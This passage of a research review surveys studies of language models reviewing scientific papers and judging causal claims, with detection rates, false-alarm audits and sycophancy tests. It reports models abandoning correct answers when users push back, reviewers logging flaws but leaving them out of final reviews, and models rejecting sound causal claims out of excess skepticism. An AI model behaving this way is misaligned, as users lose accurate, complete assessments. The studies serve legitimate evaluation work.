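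The prompt also affects how many errors models find. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark for locating errors in papers, criticises Dycke and Gurevych for requesting a review without explicitly asking the model to find errors. Alharbi tested the difference by planting 145 errors in 55 papers. The two models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when the prompt included one sentence telling them to verify the paper. The prompt therefore explains part of the failure, as it did with the flawed mathematics problems, but the models missed most of the errors with either prompt.

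Some of the reviewers may not have been given the evidence they needed. Dycke and Gurevych removed every appendix and cut off the end of any paper that was too long for a model to process well. They suspect that Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, lost important content this way. The reviewers also received only text, so they couldn't check claims against graphs.

The models are also old. The researchers ran the reviews in mid-2025 with a July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini and an April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. An earlier test, *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, reported that GPT-4o-mini found around 40% of errors. Dycke and Gurevych attribute the difference in results to the type of error, since a model can spot an error in a standard formula from memory without following an argument. That is plausible, but the two tests also used different measures. The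 earlier one counted whether a review identified the error, which is easier to show than a change in the average review.

### Counting mentions of the flaw

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) used the same damaged papers to count how often reviews mention the planted error. Its system, also called ProReviewer, is an agent that chooses which section or table to read next. As it reads, it logs the paper's claims, its own questions and its notes, and marks each claim as supported, weak, invalid or still to be verified. Every weakness in its final review must cite log entries. A typical review takes about 20 steps.

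ProReviewer runs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model that the researchers trained on papers and reviews from the ICLR 2025 conference. They removed that conference's papers from the test, which left 115 papers with three damaged versions each. GPT-5.4 nano judged whether any weakness listed in a review identified the planted error, and the researchers counted only its high-confidence matches. For comparison, they tested three prompted systems on a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, and three other reviewers trained on Qwen3-8B.

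| Reviewer | Model | Findings | Results | Conclusions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | Qwen3-8B | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
| TreeReview | Qwen3.5-397B | 10% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| ReviewRL | Qwen3-8B | 12% | 16% | 22% | 17% |
| AgentReview | Qwen3.5-397B | 10% | 16% | 20% | 15% |
| DeepReview | Qwen3-8B | 3% | 2% | 9% | 5% |
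| CycleReviewer | Qwen3-8B | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% |

The best reviewer mentioned about one in four planted errors. That rate is compatible with the earlier result of no significant average effect, because so few mentions could easily be lost in the ordinary variation between reviews. ProReviewer's clearest advantage was on errors in findings, where it mentioned more than twice as many as any of the large-model systems. It did no better than AI-Scientist-v2 on errors in conclusions.

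Even the 27% may be slightly too high. When humans checked 50 of the judge's decisions, 88% of the matches it had accepted were correct. At that rate, about 24 of ProReviewer's 27 percentage points would be correct matches, although the judge may also have missed some real mentions. It sometimes counted a general request to discuss whether the results would hold elsewhere as a mention of the specific overclaim. Reviewers also make such requests about sound papers. Fang and colleagues didn't run the judge on reviews of the undamaged papers, which would have shown how often it finds a match when nobody has planted an error.

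None of the reviewers in the table runs on a leading 2026 model. Those models find far more errors in other tests, and in the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues, most had low rates of clearly false flags on clean papers.

### Errors that ProReviewer missed

Fang and colleagues read the logs and reviews for 150 of ProReviewer's misses, 50 for each type of damage. The misses had different causes.

When a paper's results had been altered, the agent failed to recheck the changed number in about half of the cases. In one case, the edit changed a single table entry so that the paper's method no longer beat a rival. The text still claimed an improvement, and the agent marked the claim as supported without comparing it with the changed entry. A human referee could make the same mistake with a dense table. A user could reduce the risk by asking the model to list each claimed improvement beside the numbers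 that support it.

In 44% of the cases where the review missed a damaged conclusion, the agent had recorded the inconsistency in its log but left it out of the review. For example, it marked one conclusion as weak for overstating the results, but its final list of weaknesses mentioned only missing comparisons and a lack of further experiments. If the 50 cases are typical, ProReviewer noticed about 59% of the damaged conclusions and reported 27%, so an author could learn more from the log than from the review.

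But the log has errors of its own. In a separate audit, two human reviewers checked 120 strengths and weaknesses from reviews of 30 ordinary papers, along with the 172 log entries behind them. They judged that 12.8% of the entries misrepresented the paper. Some contained a number from the wrong row or column of a table. Another attributed to the authors an explanation they never gave for a small saving in computation, and the review repeated it in a criticism. An author who read the whole log would find more real gaps but would also have to check more false ones.

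Among the damaged findings, reversed causes were the hardest errors to catch. Suppose researchers make a model write longer explanations and find that its answers become more accurate. The reversed finding would say that greater accuracy makes the model write longer explanations. Both claims sound reasonable, and both fit a table in which length and accuracy rise together. Only the first matches the method, because the researchers set the length and measured the accuracy. Checking the numbers won't reveal the mistake, so a reviewer has to compare the wording of the finding with what the researchers controlled.

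In 12 of the 50 missed findings, cause and effect were reversed. ProReviewer vaguely touched on the problem in three of them. These figures don't give a detection rate for such reversals, because Fang and colleagues selected only cases that ProReviewer had missed.

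## Errors planted in recent preprints

The automatic reviewers that did not react to broken logic on average ran on models from mid-2025 or earlier. Zubeldia and colleagues audited newer ones by planting 357 errors in 30 preprints and checking whether each review identified them. Half of the preprints were astrophysics papers from one day in April 2026, and half were machine-learning papers from one day in July. All 30 appeared after the models' training data ended, so a model couldn't catch an error by matching the text against a memorized original.

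### How the audit worked

Each paper had a clean copy and three damaged copies. Each damaged copy contained four errors, one of each type. Across the three copies, each type appeared once at each level of severity. This gave 12 errors per paper, except for one astrophysics paper that had too few equations for the mathematical errors. The table shows examples from the astrophysics papers.

| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
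|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Changes a figure quoted from another paper from 14.3% to 16.5% | Says that simulations predicted something the cited paper observed | Turns an upper limit from another paper into a lower limit |
| Numerics | Changes a range in the abstract from 0.29–0.34 to 0.29–0.35 | Reduces a sample of 290,000 galaxies to 29,000 in one place | Splits a whole into parts of 40% and 75% |
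| Mathematics | Flips the sign of a minor term | Replaces a sum with a product | Replaces a standard formula with a similar but false one |
| General issues | Writes "affect" for "effect" | Mentions "preliminary checks" that appear nowhere else in the paper | Extends a finding about one kind of orbiting pair to every kind |

Language models wrote these errors. A program accepted an edit if it changed one identifiable passage and the paper still compiled, but it couldn't check whether the new text was wrong. For example, a careful referee might accept a planted sentence that mentions a preliminary check without reporting it in full, because authors often do this.

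Six of the 12 reviewers were single calls to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, with each model tested on a short prompt and a long one. The short prompt asked in one sentence for a journal referee's report, and the long one gave 5,946 words of instructions on what to check. Two more reviewers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same two prompts. It could also run programs and download papers. Three were publicly available tools, and the last was Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which divides the work among specialised agents.

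Three model judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decided by majority whether a review had named an error. The correlation between any two of them was at least 0.90. One researcher also made 132 of these decisions, all for a single paper, without seeing the judges' verdicts. The researcher agreed with the judges on 127 and rejected a detection they had credited in each of the other five, so the published rates may be slightly too high. Zubeldia and colleagues found no sign that judges favoured reviews by models from their own company.

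### Detection rates

| Reviewer | Prompt | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Short | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Long | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Short | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Long | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Short | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Long | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | Short | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | Long | 61.0% | 73.3% |
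| Skepthical | Its own | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | Its own | 40.7% | Not run |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | Its own | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | Its own | 1.1% | 1.7% |

For most of the stronger systems, the 95% confidence intervals extend five to nine percentage points either way. The differences between the three models on the short prompt are much larger than that. On astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found five times as many errors as Gemini, mostly because it found far more numerical and mathematical ones. OpenReviewer-8B did worst. Its developers had trained it on about 79,000 conference reviews, but that evidently didn't teach this small model to find errors.

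Citation errors were the hardest type to find in astrophysics. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 found 80.0% of the numerical errors there but only 22.2% of the citation errors. A model can detect that two numbers in a paper disagree from the paper alone, but catching a misquoted number usually requires information from the cited paper.

Companies have since released stronger models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which found most of the flaws in MathErrataBench. Those flaws were all mathematical, so its score isn't directly comparable with these.

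### What longer instructions changed

Gemini found 2.4% of the mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers when given the short prompt and 45.2% when given the long one. So it could find many errors that it didn't report when simply asked for a review. Referees don't usually recalculate every equation, so a model that imitates a referee may not either.

Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word prompt that named the four types of error with a brief example of each. The table gives the results of all three prompts on the astrophysics papers. The last column shows what share of a reviewer's objections to clean copies were clearly false.

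| Model | Prompt | All errors found | General issues found | False objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Short | 60.5% | 66.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 471 words | 68.9% | 68.9% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Long | 61.3% | 72.7% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Short | 36.7% | 48.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 471 words | 52.5% | 44.4% | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Long | 53.3% | 58.1% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Short | 11.9% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
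| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 471 words | 20.9% | 11.1% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Long | 37.3% | 35.6% | 5.6% |

The 471-word prompt helped all three models find more errors overall, but it didn't clearly help with general issues, and Gemini found fewer than half as many of those as before. This may be because a short checklist draws a model's attention to sums and equations. False objections also increased sharply, and most of the extra ones were about mathematics. On the machine-learning papers, the 471-word and long prompts led to similar rates of false objections.

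### Running code and reading the cited papers

Claude Code rarely used its tools unless it was given instructions on what to check. With the short prompt, it just read each astrophysics paper and replied, and it found fewer errors than a single call to the same model. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 multi-line Python scripts while reviewing those papers and found 91.1% of their numerical errors, compared with 79.1% for the single call.

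However, it never downloaded a cited paper in those runs, although it could have. Skepthical has to retrieve the papers behind the claims it selects for checking. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. When Skepthical missed a citation error, it was usually because it hadn't selected the altered claim.

On the machine-learning papers, retrieval gave no such advantage, and Claude Code found slightly more citation errors than Skepthical (60.0% against 53.3%). Part of the reason is that a reader who knew the field could reject more of the machine-learning citation errors without opening the source. By Claude's classification, this was true of 14 of the 45 errors, compared with 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The models also seemed to know the machine-learning literature better. Retrieval is therefore most useful for subjects the model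 doesn't know well.

Skepthical took about 24 minutes and cost $2.41 per paper, while a single call took one or two minutes and cost about 50 cents. GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt found almost as many errors as Skepthical in both fields, but its share of false objections was at least five times as high.

Skepthical and Claude Code also caught different errors. The correlation between their results on the astrophysics papers implies that together they found a little over 80% of the errors, compared with 71% for Skepthical alone. An author who uses both would have to check the false objections from both.

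### How close "general issues" come to gaps

General issues are the type closest to a gap in an argument, but the category is mixed. The subtle ones are typos, broken references and inconsistent symbols. The clear ones include references to the wrong figure, contradictions between methods and results, and appeals to evidence that the paper doesn't contain. The blatant ones include abstracts that contradict the results and conclusions far broader than the evidence supports.

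Zubeldia and colleagues averaged the detection rates of all the reviewers except the two weakest.

| General issues | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 54% | 71% |
| Clear | 41% | 45% |
| Blatant | 69% | 81% |

For the other three types, blatant errors were easier to find than subtle ones, and clear errors usually fell in between. Among general issues, clear errors were the hardest to find, because a typo is easier to spot than missing evidence. Excluding the typos and other subtle errors hardly changes the average in astrophysics and lowers it from 66% to 63% in machine learning. For a user who mainly wants to catch unsupported steps, the 41% and 45% are still more relevant than the overall rate.

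The long prompt may also have an unfair advantage on these errors. It contains Skepthical's instructions, which tell the reviewer to look for "phantom evidence" and sweeping generalisations, and the researchers planted both. They finalised the instructions before the astrophysics papers appeared, so they couldn't have adapted them to those papers. But the instructions and the list of planted errors overlap a lot, and a long prompt may help less with kinds of gap it doesn't mention.

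### Errors that undermine a paper's main claims

*FLAWS* concentrates on errors that matter to a paper's argument. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro listed a machine-learning paper's main claims and, for each one, edited the text so that the claim no longer held. The same model then searched the edited paper for the error, and the researchers discarded any error the model found. After this and other filters, about 5% of GPT-5's errors and 32% of Gemini's remained. The researchers kept one error per paper from each model, for a total of 713. They checked 118 by hand and judged 110 to be valid scientific errors.

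Five models were then prompted to find errors, not to write a review. They could return up to ten passages in order of importance.

| Model | First passage | First three | Up to ten | Median passages returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4–5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
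| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

GPT-5's lead over Gemini is much smaller when counting each model's first three passages than when counting its first ten, partly because Gemini usually stopped at four. GPT-5's longer list also gives readers more to check, and a reader who checked all nine passages would still miss the planted error more than half the time. The test includes no copies without a planted error, and nobody checked whether the other passages contained real errors. A model also gets credit for pointing to the right passage even if it misunderstands the error.

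These rates are much lower than GPT-5.5's in the audit, but they are a poor estimate of how often a model misses an ordinary error, because the filtering removed the errors that were easiest to find for the model that planted them. This probably helps explain why GPT-5 found only 30.9% of its own errors, compared with 44.0% of Gemini's. Even so, the results suggest that a model can produce a plausible conceptual error that it can't find when it reads the paper afresh.

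### The AAAI-26 pilot

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes AAAI-26, the first large conference to give every paper under full review an official AI review. In late 2025, the conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages, with access to code and web search in some stages. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

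To test the system, the researchers had GPT-5.4 plant 783 errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. They compared the system with a single prompt asking for a review. Two people independently judged whether each of 35 planted errors was serious enough for a referee to mention.

| Kind of error | Single prompt | Full system | Both people judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35.3% | 67.3% | 5 of 6 |
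| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.7% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 75.5% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26.0% | 44.8% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 42.9% | 63.9% | 22 of 35 |

"Story" covers the problem a paper sets out to solve and whether the evidence supports its main message, so it is the category closest to gaps in an argument. The full system's improvement over the single prompt was also largest in this category. The stage that examined a paper's significance found 53.3% of the significance errors, but the final reviews mentioned only 44.8%, so some correct criticisms never reached the author, as with ProReviewer's log.

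The overall rate of 63.9% is hard to interpret because many of the planted errors were doubtful. If the sample of 35 is typical, a critic that mentioned only the errors both people considered valid would score about 63%. Comparing the rate with the single prompt's is more informative, because both were tested on the same errors. But the researchers tested only papers with planted errors, so they don't know how many false alarms the extra stages caused.

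They also surveyed authors, reviewers and the conference's senior committee members, and received 5,834 responses. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors, but thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors of their own and to overemphasise minor issues. 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% didn't.

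Among reviewers and committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to find, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the review had changed their view of the paper.

Biswas and colleagues warn that people chose whether to respond to the survey. The AI reviews also gave no scores or recommendations, so authors may have had less reason to resent them. Many respondents valued these reviews, but their answers can't establish how often the criticisms were right.

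### What the audit counted as a false alarm

The audit by Zubeldia and colleagues measures false alarms only narrowly. GPT-4.1 extracted the clearly stated objections from each review of a clean copy, leaving out hesitant ones and matters of interpretation. The researchers then classified each extracted objection as real, clearly false or ambiguous. The false-positive rate is the share they classified as clearly false.

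In astrophysics, the share of objections that were clearly false was below 9% for every reviewer except the two small open models. In machine learning, it was below 10% for six of the other nine reviewers and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the remaining three, which were single models with the long prompt. Skepthical's rate in astrophysics was 2.8%, or three of its 106 objections to 15 papers. However, the researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide whether mathematical objections were true, so the module may have repeated its mistakes when it checked Skepthical's objections.

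Among the stronger systems, 30% of the mathematical objections to the astrophysics papers were clearly false, as were 67% of those to the machine-learning papers. Only 3% of the objections about general issues were clearly false, but this is weak evidence that the systems find real gaps, because few objections of this kind can be clearly false. For example, "The authors should discuss other explanations" is hard to refute even if it doesn't help the author.

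The judges also agreed much less about these objections than about planted errors, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.58, and no person checked their verdicts. Ambiguous objections count towards the total but not as false alarms, so a false-alarm rate of 3% doesn't mean that the other 97% of objections were correct.

### Natural errors in published papers

*To Err Is Human* gives a more direct measure of precision, because people checked the objections. Its checker used GPT-5 twice, first to look for objective mistakes and then to remove false alarms. The researchers chose 60 published AI papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, and read all 316 of its objections to them. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

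One confirmed mistake was a gap in a proof that a method for summarising networks always gives different networks different summaries. The proof assumed that if two summaries matched, the networks' nodes also matched one by one. The checker objected that the summary pools the nodes' values without recording which node each came from.

A human reviewer then found a counterexample using two networks, each with two unconnected nodes. The first starts with the values 0 and 2, which the method turns into 1 and 3. The second starts with 1 and 3, which the method turns into 0 and 2. Both summaries contain 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the theorem is false.

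The human reviewers considered only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive, meaning that they could affect the results or mislead a reader. The checker had labelled 76 as substantive, including 62 of those 86. Its severity labels could therefore help an author decide what to read first, but an author who read only the objections labelled substantive would miss the other 24.

False alarms usually came from unusual notation or from errors in converting the PDF to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root and the checker reported the resulting formula as a mistake. In another, the checker misread the indentation of a procedure and attached an "else" to the wrong condition. An author can quickly dismiss such objections by looking at the original page. Also giving a model the images may not solve the problem, since Alharbi found that two older models detected fewer errors when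 given a paper's figures.

The researchers measured detection separately by planting 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of the errors. If it finds real mistakes at the same rate, the 60 published papers contained very roughly seven mistakes each, of which it found four or five. The 83.2% may also be too high for other papers, because these 60 all had a potentially serious objection and the people checking the objections had built the checker.

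### Checking the premises of a critique

An objection is an argument, and it can rest on a false premise. Suppose a referee writes, "The method won't work on large datasets, because the authors tested it only on small ones." The stated premise is false if the appendix reports a test on ten million images. The objection also has an unstated premise, that success on small datasets is weak evidence of success on large ones. That could be false too, for example if the authors have proved that the method's accuracy doesn't depend on size.

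For *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), fifteen graduate students examined human reviews of 40 papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2021 and 2023. They found that 15.2% of the weaknesses listed were incorrect or rested on an incorrect premise, and that the paper already answered 26.4% of the reviewers' questions. Human critiques are therefore far from a perfect standard for judging a model's critiques.

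The students often disagreed when they rated whole objections, because a single objection could combine true and false premises. The researchers used AAR, the predecessor of GAAR, to rebuild each objection as a list of stated and unstated premises. People or models could then rate each premise from 1 (false) to 5 (true). Under the stricter of two scoring rules, an objection counted as misinformed if even one premise was false.

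Splitting the objections made the models agree more closely with the human ratings. The table uses a version of kappa that treats near misses as partial agreement.

| Model | Whole objection | Individual premises |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Even the better figures show only modest agreement, so a model that checks premises this way can't replace the author's own reading. The strict rule also magnifies small mistakes. The objections averaged about four premises each, and a checker that wrongly rejects 5% of true premises, independently, will reject about 19% of objections whose four premises are all true.

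The models did worst on objections that came without a reason, such as "the contribution is limited". No model's kappa with the human ratings exceeded 0.18 on these objections, partly because many are value judgements. Authors who get such an objection from a model can ask the model for its reasons and compare each one with the paper.

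## Deciding whether a causal claim is supported

Referees often object that a paper's evidence for a causal claim shows only a correlation. This objection is sometimes wrong, so a useful critic has to recognise sound causal reasoning as well as flawed reasoning.

### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, sorts causal questions into three levels. The claim that free school breakfasts raise test scores leads to a question at each level.

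| Level | Question | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Are pupils who get free breakfasts more likely to pass? | $P(y \mid x)$ |
| Intervention | If a school started giving free breakfasts, how many pupils would pass? | $P(y \mid do(x))$ |
| Counterfactual | Would this pupil, who got the breakfasts and passed, have failed without them? | $P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y)$ |

Here $x$ means getting free breakfasts, $x'$ means not getting them, $y$ means passing, and $y'$ means not passing. The term $do(x)$ means that someone gives pupils the breakfasts, instead of observing which pupils already get them.

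School records are enough to answer the association question but not the intervention question, because school funding may be a confounder. A city could answer the intervention question by choosing at random which schools get breakfasts. The counterfactual question would still be open, because the experiment compares groups and can't show which of the pupils who passed would have failed without the breakfasts.

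### Four common traps

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) tested models with CausalT3, a set of 454 short stories, each with a causal claim. Many of the stories contain a trap. In one, patients who receive Drug X die more often than other patients, but doctors give the drug mainly to the sickest patients when other treatments fail. Severity of illness is a confounder, so the higher death rate doesn't show that the drug is harmful.

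Selection can create a correlation between traits that are otherwise unrelated. In another story, a company interviews only applicants who have either top grades or experience at a start-up. Among the people it interviews, those with top grades are less likely to have start-up experience. This would happen even if grades had no effect on experience, because anyone who got an interview without top grades must have start-up experience.

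A claim can also reverse cause and effect. People who use walking sticks may have had more falls than people who don't, but a fall often prompts someone to buy a stick.

Simpson's paradox is a pattern in which a comparison between two groups reverses when someone splits them into subgroups. Chang's example is about two university departments. These invented numbers fit it:

| Applicants admitted | Department A | Department B |
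|---|---|---|
| Science | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Humanities | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All | 42 of 100 (42%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

Department A admits a larger share of both science and humanities applicants than Department B does, but a smaller share overall, because most of its applicants are in the humanities, where both departments reject most people. If each department had equal numbers of both, A would admit 60% and B 50%. The overall rates therefore don't show that A is harsher.

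Splitting the data into subgroups isn't always right, however. Suppose a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure. Comparing only patients who have the same blood pressure after treatment would hide the drug's benefit. A critic has to know how the subgroups arose, which can't be learned from the numbers alone.

### Rejecting sound claims and accepting flawed ones

CausalT3 also includes sound claims, so it can measure how often models wrongly reject them (false positives). At the association level, models saw only observations and had to say whether the causal claim was justified. Rejecting a flawed claim counts as a detection.

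| Model | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 96% | 60% |

A test with only flawed claims would have made all five models look excellent. In one sound case, someone strikes a match, friction produces heat and the sulphur ignites. Haiku denied that striking the match caused it to light because oxygen and the absence of wind were also necessary, but that reasoning would rule out almost every causal claim.

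Chang suspects that safety training teaches models to refuse instead of judging, but the models' answers alone can't confirm this. The sample is also small. The analysis assumes 50 sound claims at this level, but the dataset description lists only 50 claims in total at this level, so the margins of error may be wider than the roughly 14 points reported.

Models can also make the opposite error, crediting a treatment that does nothing, when they have to judge its effect from raw data. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients. In every list, patients recovered at the same rate with and without the treatment, such as 40% in both groups. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The average rating was 76 for GPT-4o mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini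 1.5 Pro. Even Gemini gave the correct answer, zero, only about a fifth of the time.

This may partly reflect a reluctance to use the end of the scale, but a model with only that bias should still have given ratings near zero, and GPT-4o mini didn't. None of the lists described a treatment that worked, so the test can't show whether the models would have rated such a treatment higher.

Whether a model identifies too many causal links or too few seems to depend on its developer and the task. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), reports that GPT models tended to identify causes where there were none, while Qwen models often labeled the information insufficient when the text did support a causal link. The survey also reports that accuracy falls sharply when an event in a long text has several causes of different strengths, as events in real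 arguments often do.

### Counterfactuals without a clear answer

At the counterfactual level of CausalT3, a model can label a claim valid, invalid or conditional. "Conditional" means that the answer depends on missing information. In one story, Alice presses a button and a light turns on. The claim is that the light wouldn't have turned on if she hadn't pressed the button. The answer key labels this claim "conditional" because the light might already have been on or might have another switch.

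In a nearly identical story, Bob presses a red button and a machine beeps. GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" because something else might trigger the beep. But Chang presents this answer as a failure and "valid" as correct.

Chang concludes that newer models can be worse at counterfactuals. GPT-5.2 rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4-Turbo, and it answered "conditional" 92% of the time. Yet a separate breakdown counts 59.5% of GPT-5.2's answers as correct and only 15% as excessive hedging. If all these figures describe the same answers, at least 32% must have been wrongly "conditional", which contradicts the 15% figure. This inconsistency makes the results weak evidence that GPT-5.2 reasons worse.

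Experts also find it hard to agree on counterfactuals. In *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, six specialists rated HIV treatment scenarios that models had written and answered. Their agreement was 0.54 for association, 0.46 for intervention and 0.33 for counterfactuals, where 1 is perfect agreement. The margins of error overlap, but the trend suggests that experts agree least on counterfactual claims.

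### What happens when the user pushes back

The 304 stories at the intervention level also tested whether models keep their answers when challenged. After a model called the reasoning valid or flawed, the user replied "I suspect your answer may not be accurate" and asked it to think again, whichever answer it had given.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct after pushback | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
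|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 27.3% | 75.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% | 12.7% | 64.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 20.7% | 75.8% | 5.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% | 20.7% | 100.0% |

Sonnet's perfect correction rate is misleading because it changed about 231 answers, only 10 of which had been wrong. GPT-5.2 changed its answers much less often, but the pushback still made about 34 correct answers wrong while fixing about 24 wrong ones. A user who asks "Are you sure?" and gets a different answer has therefore learned very little about whether the first answer was wrong.

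GPT-3.5 was the only model that improved when challenged, but this may not reflect careful rethinking. If most of the claims are flawed, a model that just became more critical would improve too. Chang doesn't report the changes separately for sound and flawed claims, so we can't rule this out.

Another prompt described the conclusion as obvious and said that the user's colleagues agreed, but most models hardly changed their judgements. However, this prompt also told the model to answer "flawed" if the user was making a mistake, which made disagreement easier than it often is in conversation.

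### Checking the answer against the reasoning

Chang noticed that a model sometimes identified a confounder in its reasoning and then called the claim valid anyway. The proposed remedy, Recursive Causal Audit, has a second model check each answer without seeing the answer key. The checker passes an answer only if:

- it contains everything the instructions require;
- its parts don't contradict each other;
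- the verdict follows from the reasoning;
- the verdict doesn't rest only on what the user believes.

If an answer fails, the first model gets the checker's criticism and tries again, with an instruction to be sceptical and ignore the user's hints. On the second attempt it must also list the variables, sketch how they affect each other and state its assumptions. After repeated failures it must also say what evidence would change its verdict. The process stops after five attempts.

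Chang plots an improvement on the counterfactual stories but gives exact figures only for mathematics. On 500 school problems that came with a wrong hint, GPT-5.1 adopted the hint 11.4% of the time when told to reason step by step, and never with the audit. Its accuracy rose from 84.2% to 90.5% with the audit, but it accepted only 88% of correct hints, compared with 100% without it. On 100 longer problems, GPT-5.1 adopted 4% of the wrong hints when it also served as the checker, compared with 8% without the audit, a difference that could be due to chance.

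The audit checks only whether a model's reasoning and verdict are consistent. Haiku's answer about the match would probably pass, because its mistaken standard for causes supports its verdict. The method is better suited to catching a model that finds a flaw but doesn't act on it, like the reviewing agent that logged problems but left them out of its review.

### Causal caution in academic and practical questions

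People rarely ask a model whether a causal claim is valid. More often, they take the claim for granted and ask what to do. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) compares these two situations. It defines causal caution as a response that says the evidence doesn't establish a cause, names a specific obstacle such as a confounder, and proposes a further check. The scoring was more lenient, counting a response as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation.

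Four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered questions about six situations in which a company had adopted AI and something had improved. Each model received two requests per situation, one for an academic assessment of the data and one for practical advice, and answered each request ten times, for a total of 480 responses. In a second run of the practical requests, the models also received a follow-up message telling them to "reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships".

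| Model | Cautious: academic question | Cautious: practical request | Cautious: after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Okumura concludes that the models hold back doubts they are able to express because they are trying to be helpful. But five of the six practical requests left out the data, so the models could hardly have pointed out a confounder in it. For example, the academic question about AI agents reported that a department had fewer meetings after adopting them, and asked whether the agents were the reason. The practical version said only that the company would like to adopt AI agents too, and asked where to start.

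Only one of the six practical requests repeated its statistic, a 40% reduction in the time consultants took to write reports. Three models were cautious in all ten of their responses to that request, and Gemini was cautious in four of its ten. Only 1 of the 200 responses to the other five requests was cautious. Okumura attributes the difference to wording, because the request with the statistic asked the open question "How should we judge this?" But since the same request had both the open question and the statistic, the experiment can't show whether the wording or the data made the models more cautious.

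The results show that a model asked for a plan seldom addresses whether the expected benefit is real. They are much weaker evidence that it leaves out flaws it can detect in the evidence it has been given. A user can avoid both problems by providing the evidence and asking what it supports before asking for a plan.

The follow-up message worked like the instruction to check mathematics problems for errors. But the evidence was insufficient in all six situations, so a model that always mentioned confounders would have scored 100%. Nobody tested whether the follow-up would make models doubt a well-run randomised trial. All the prompts were in Japanese, and Opus 4.7 scored every response, including its own. Okumura scored 50 of Opus's practical responses without seeing the model's scores, and the two agreed on 90% of them.

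### Causal structure or familiar wording?

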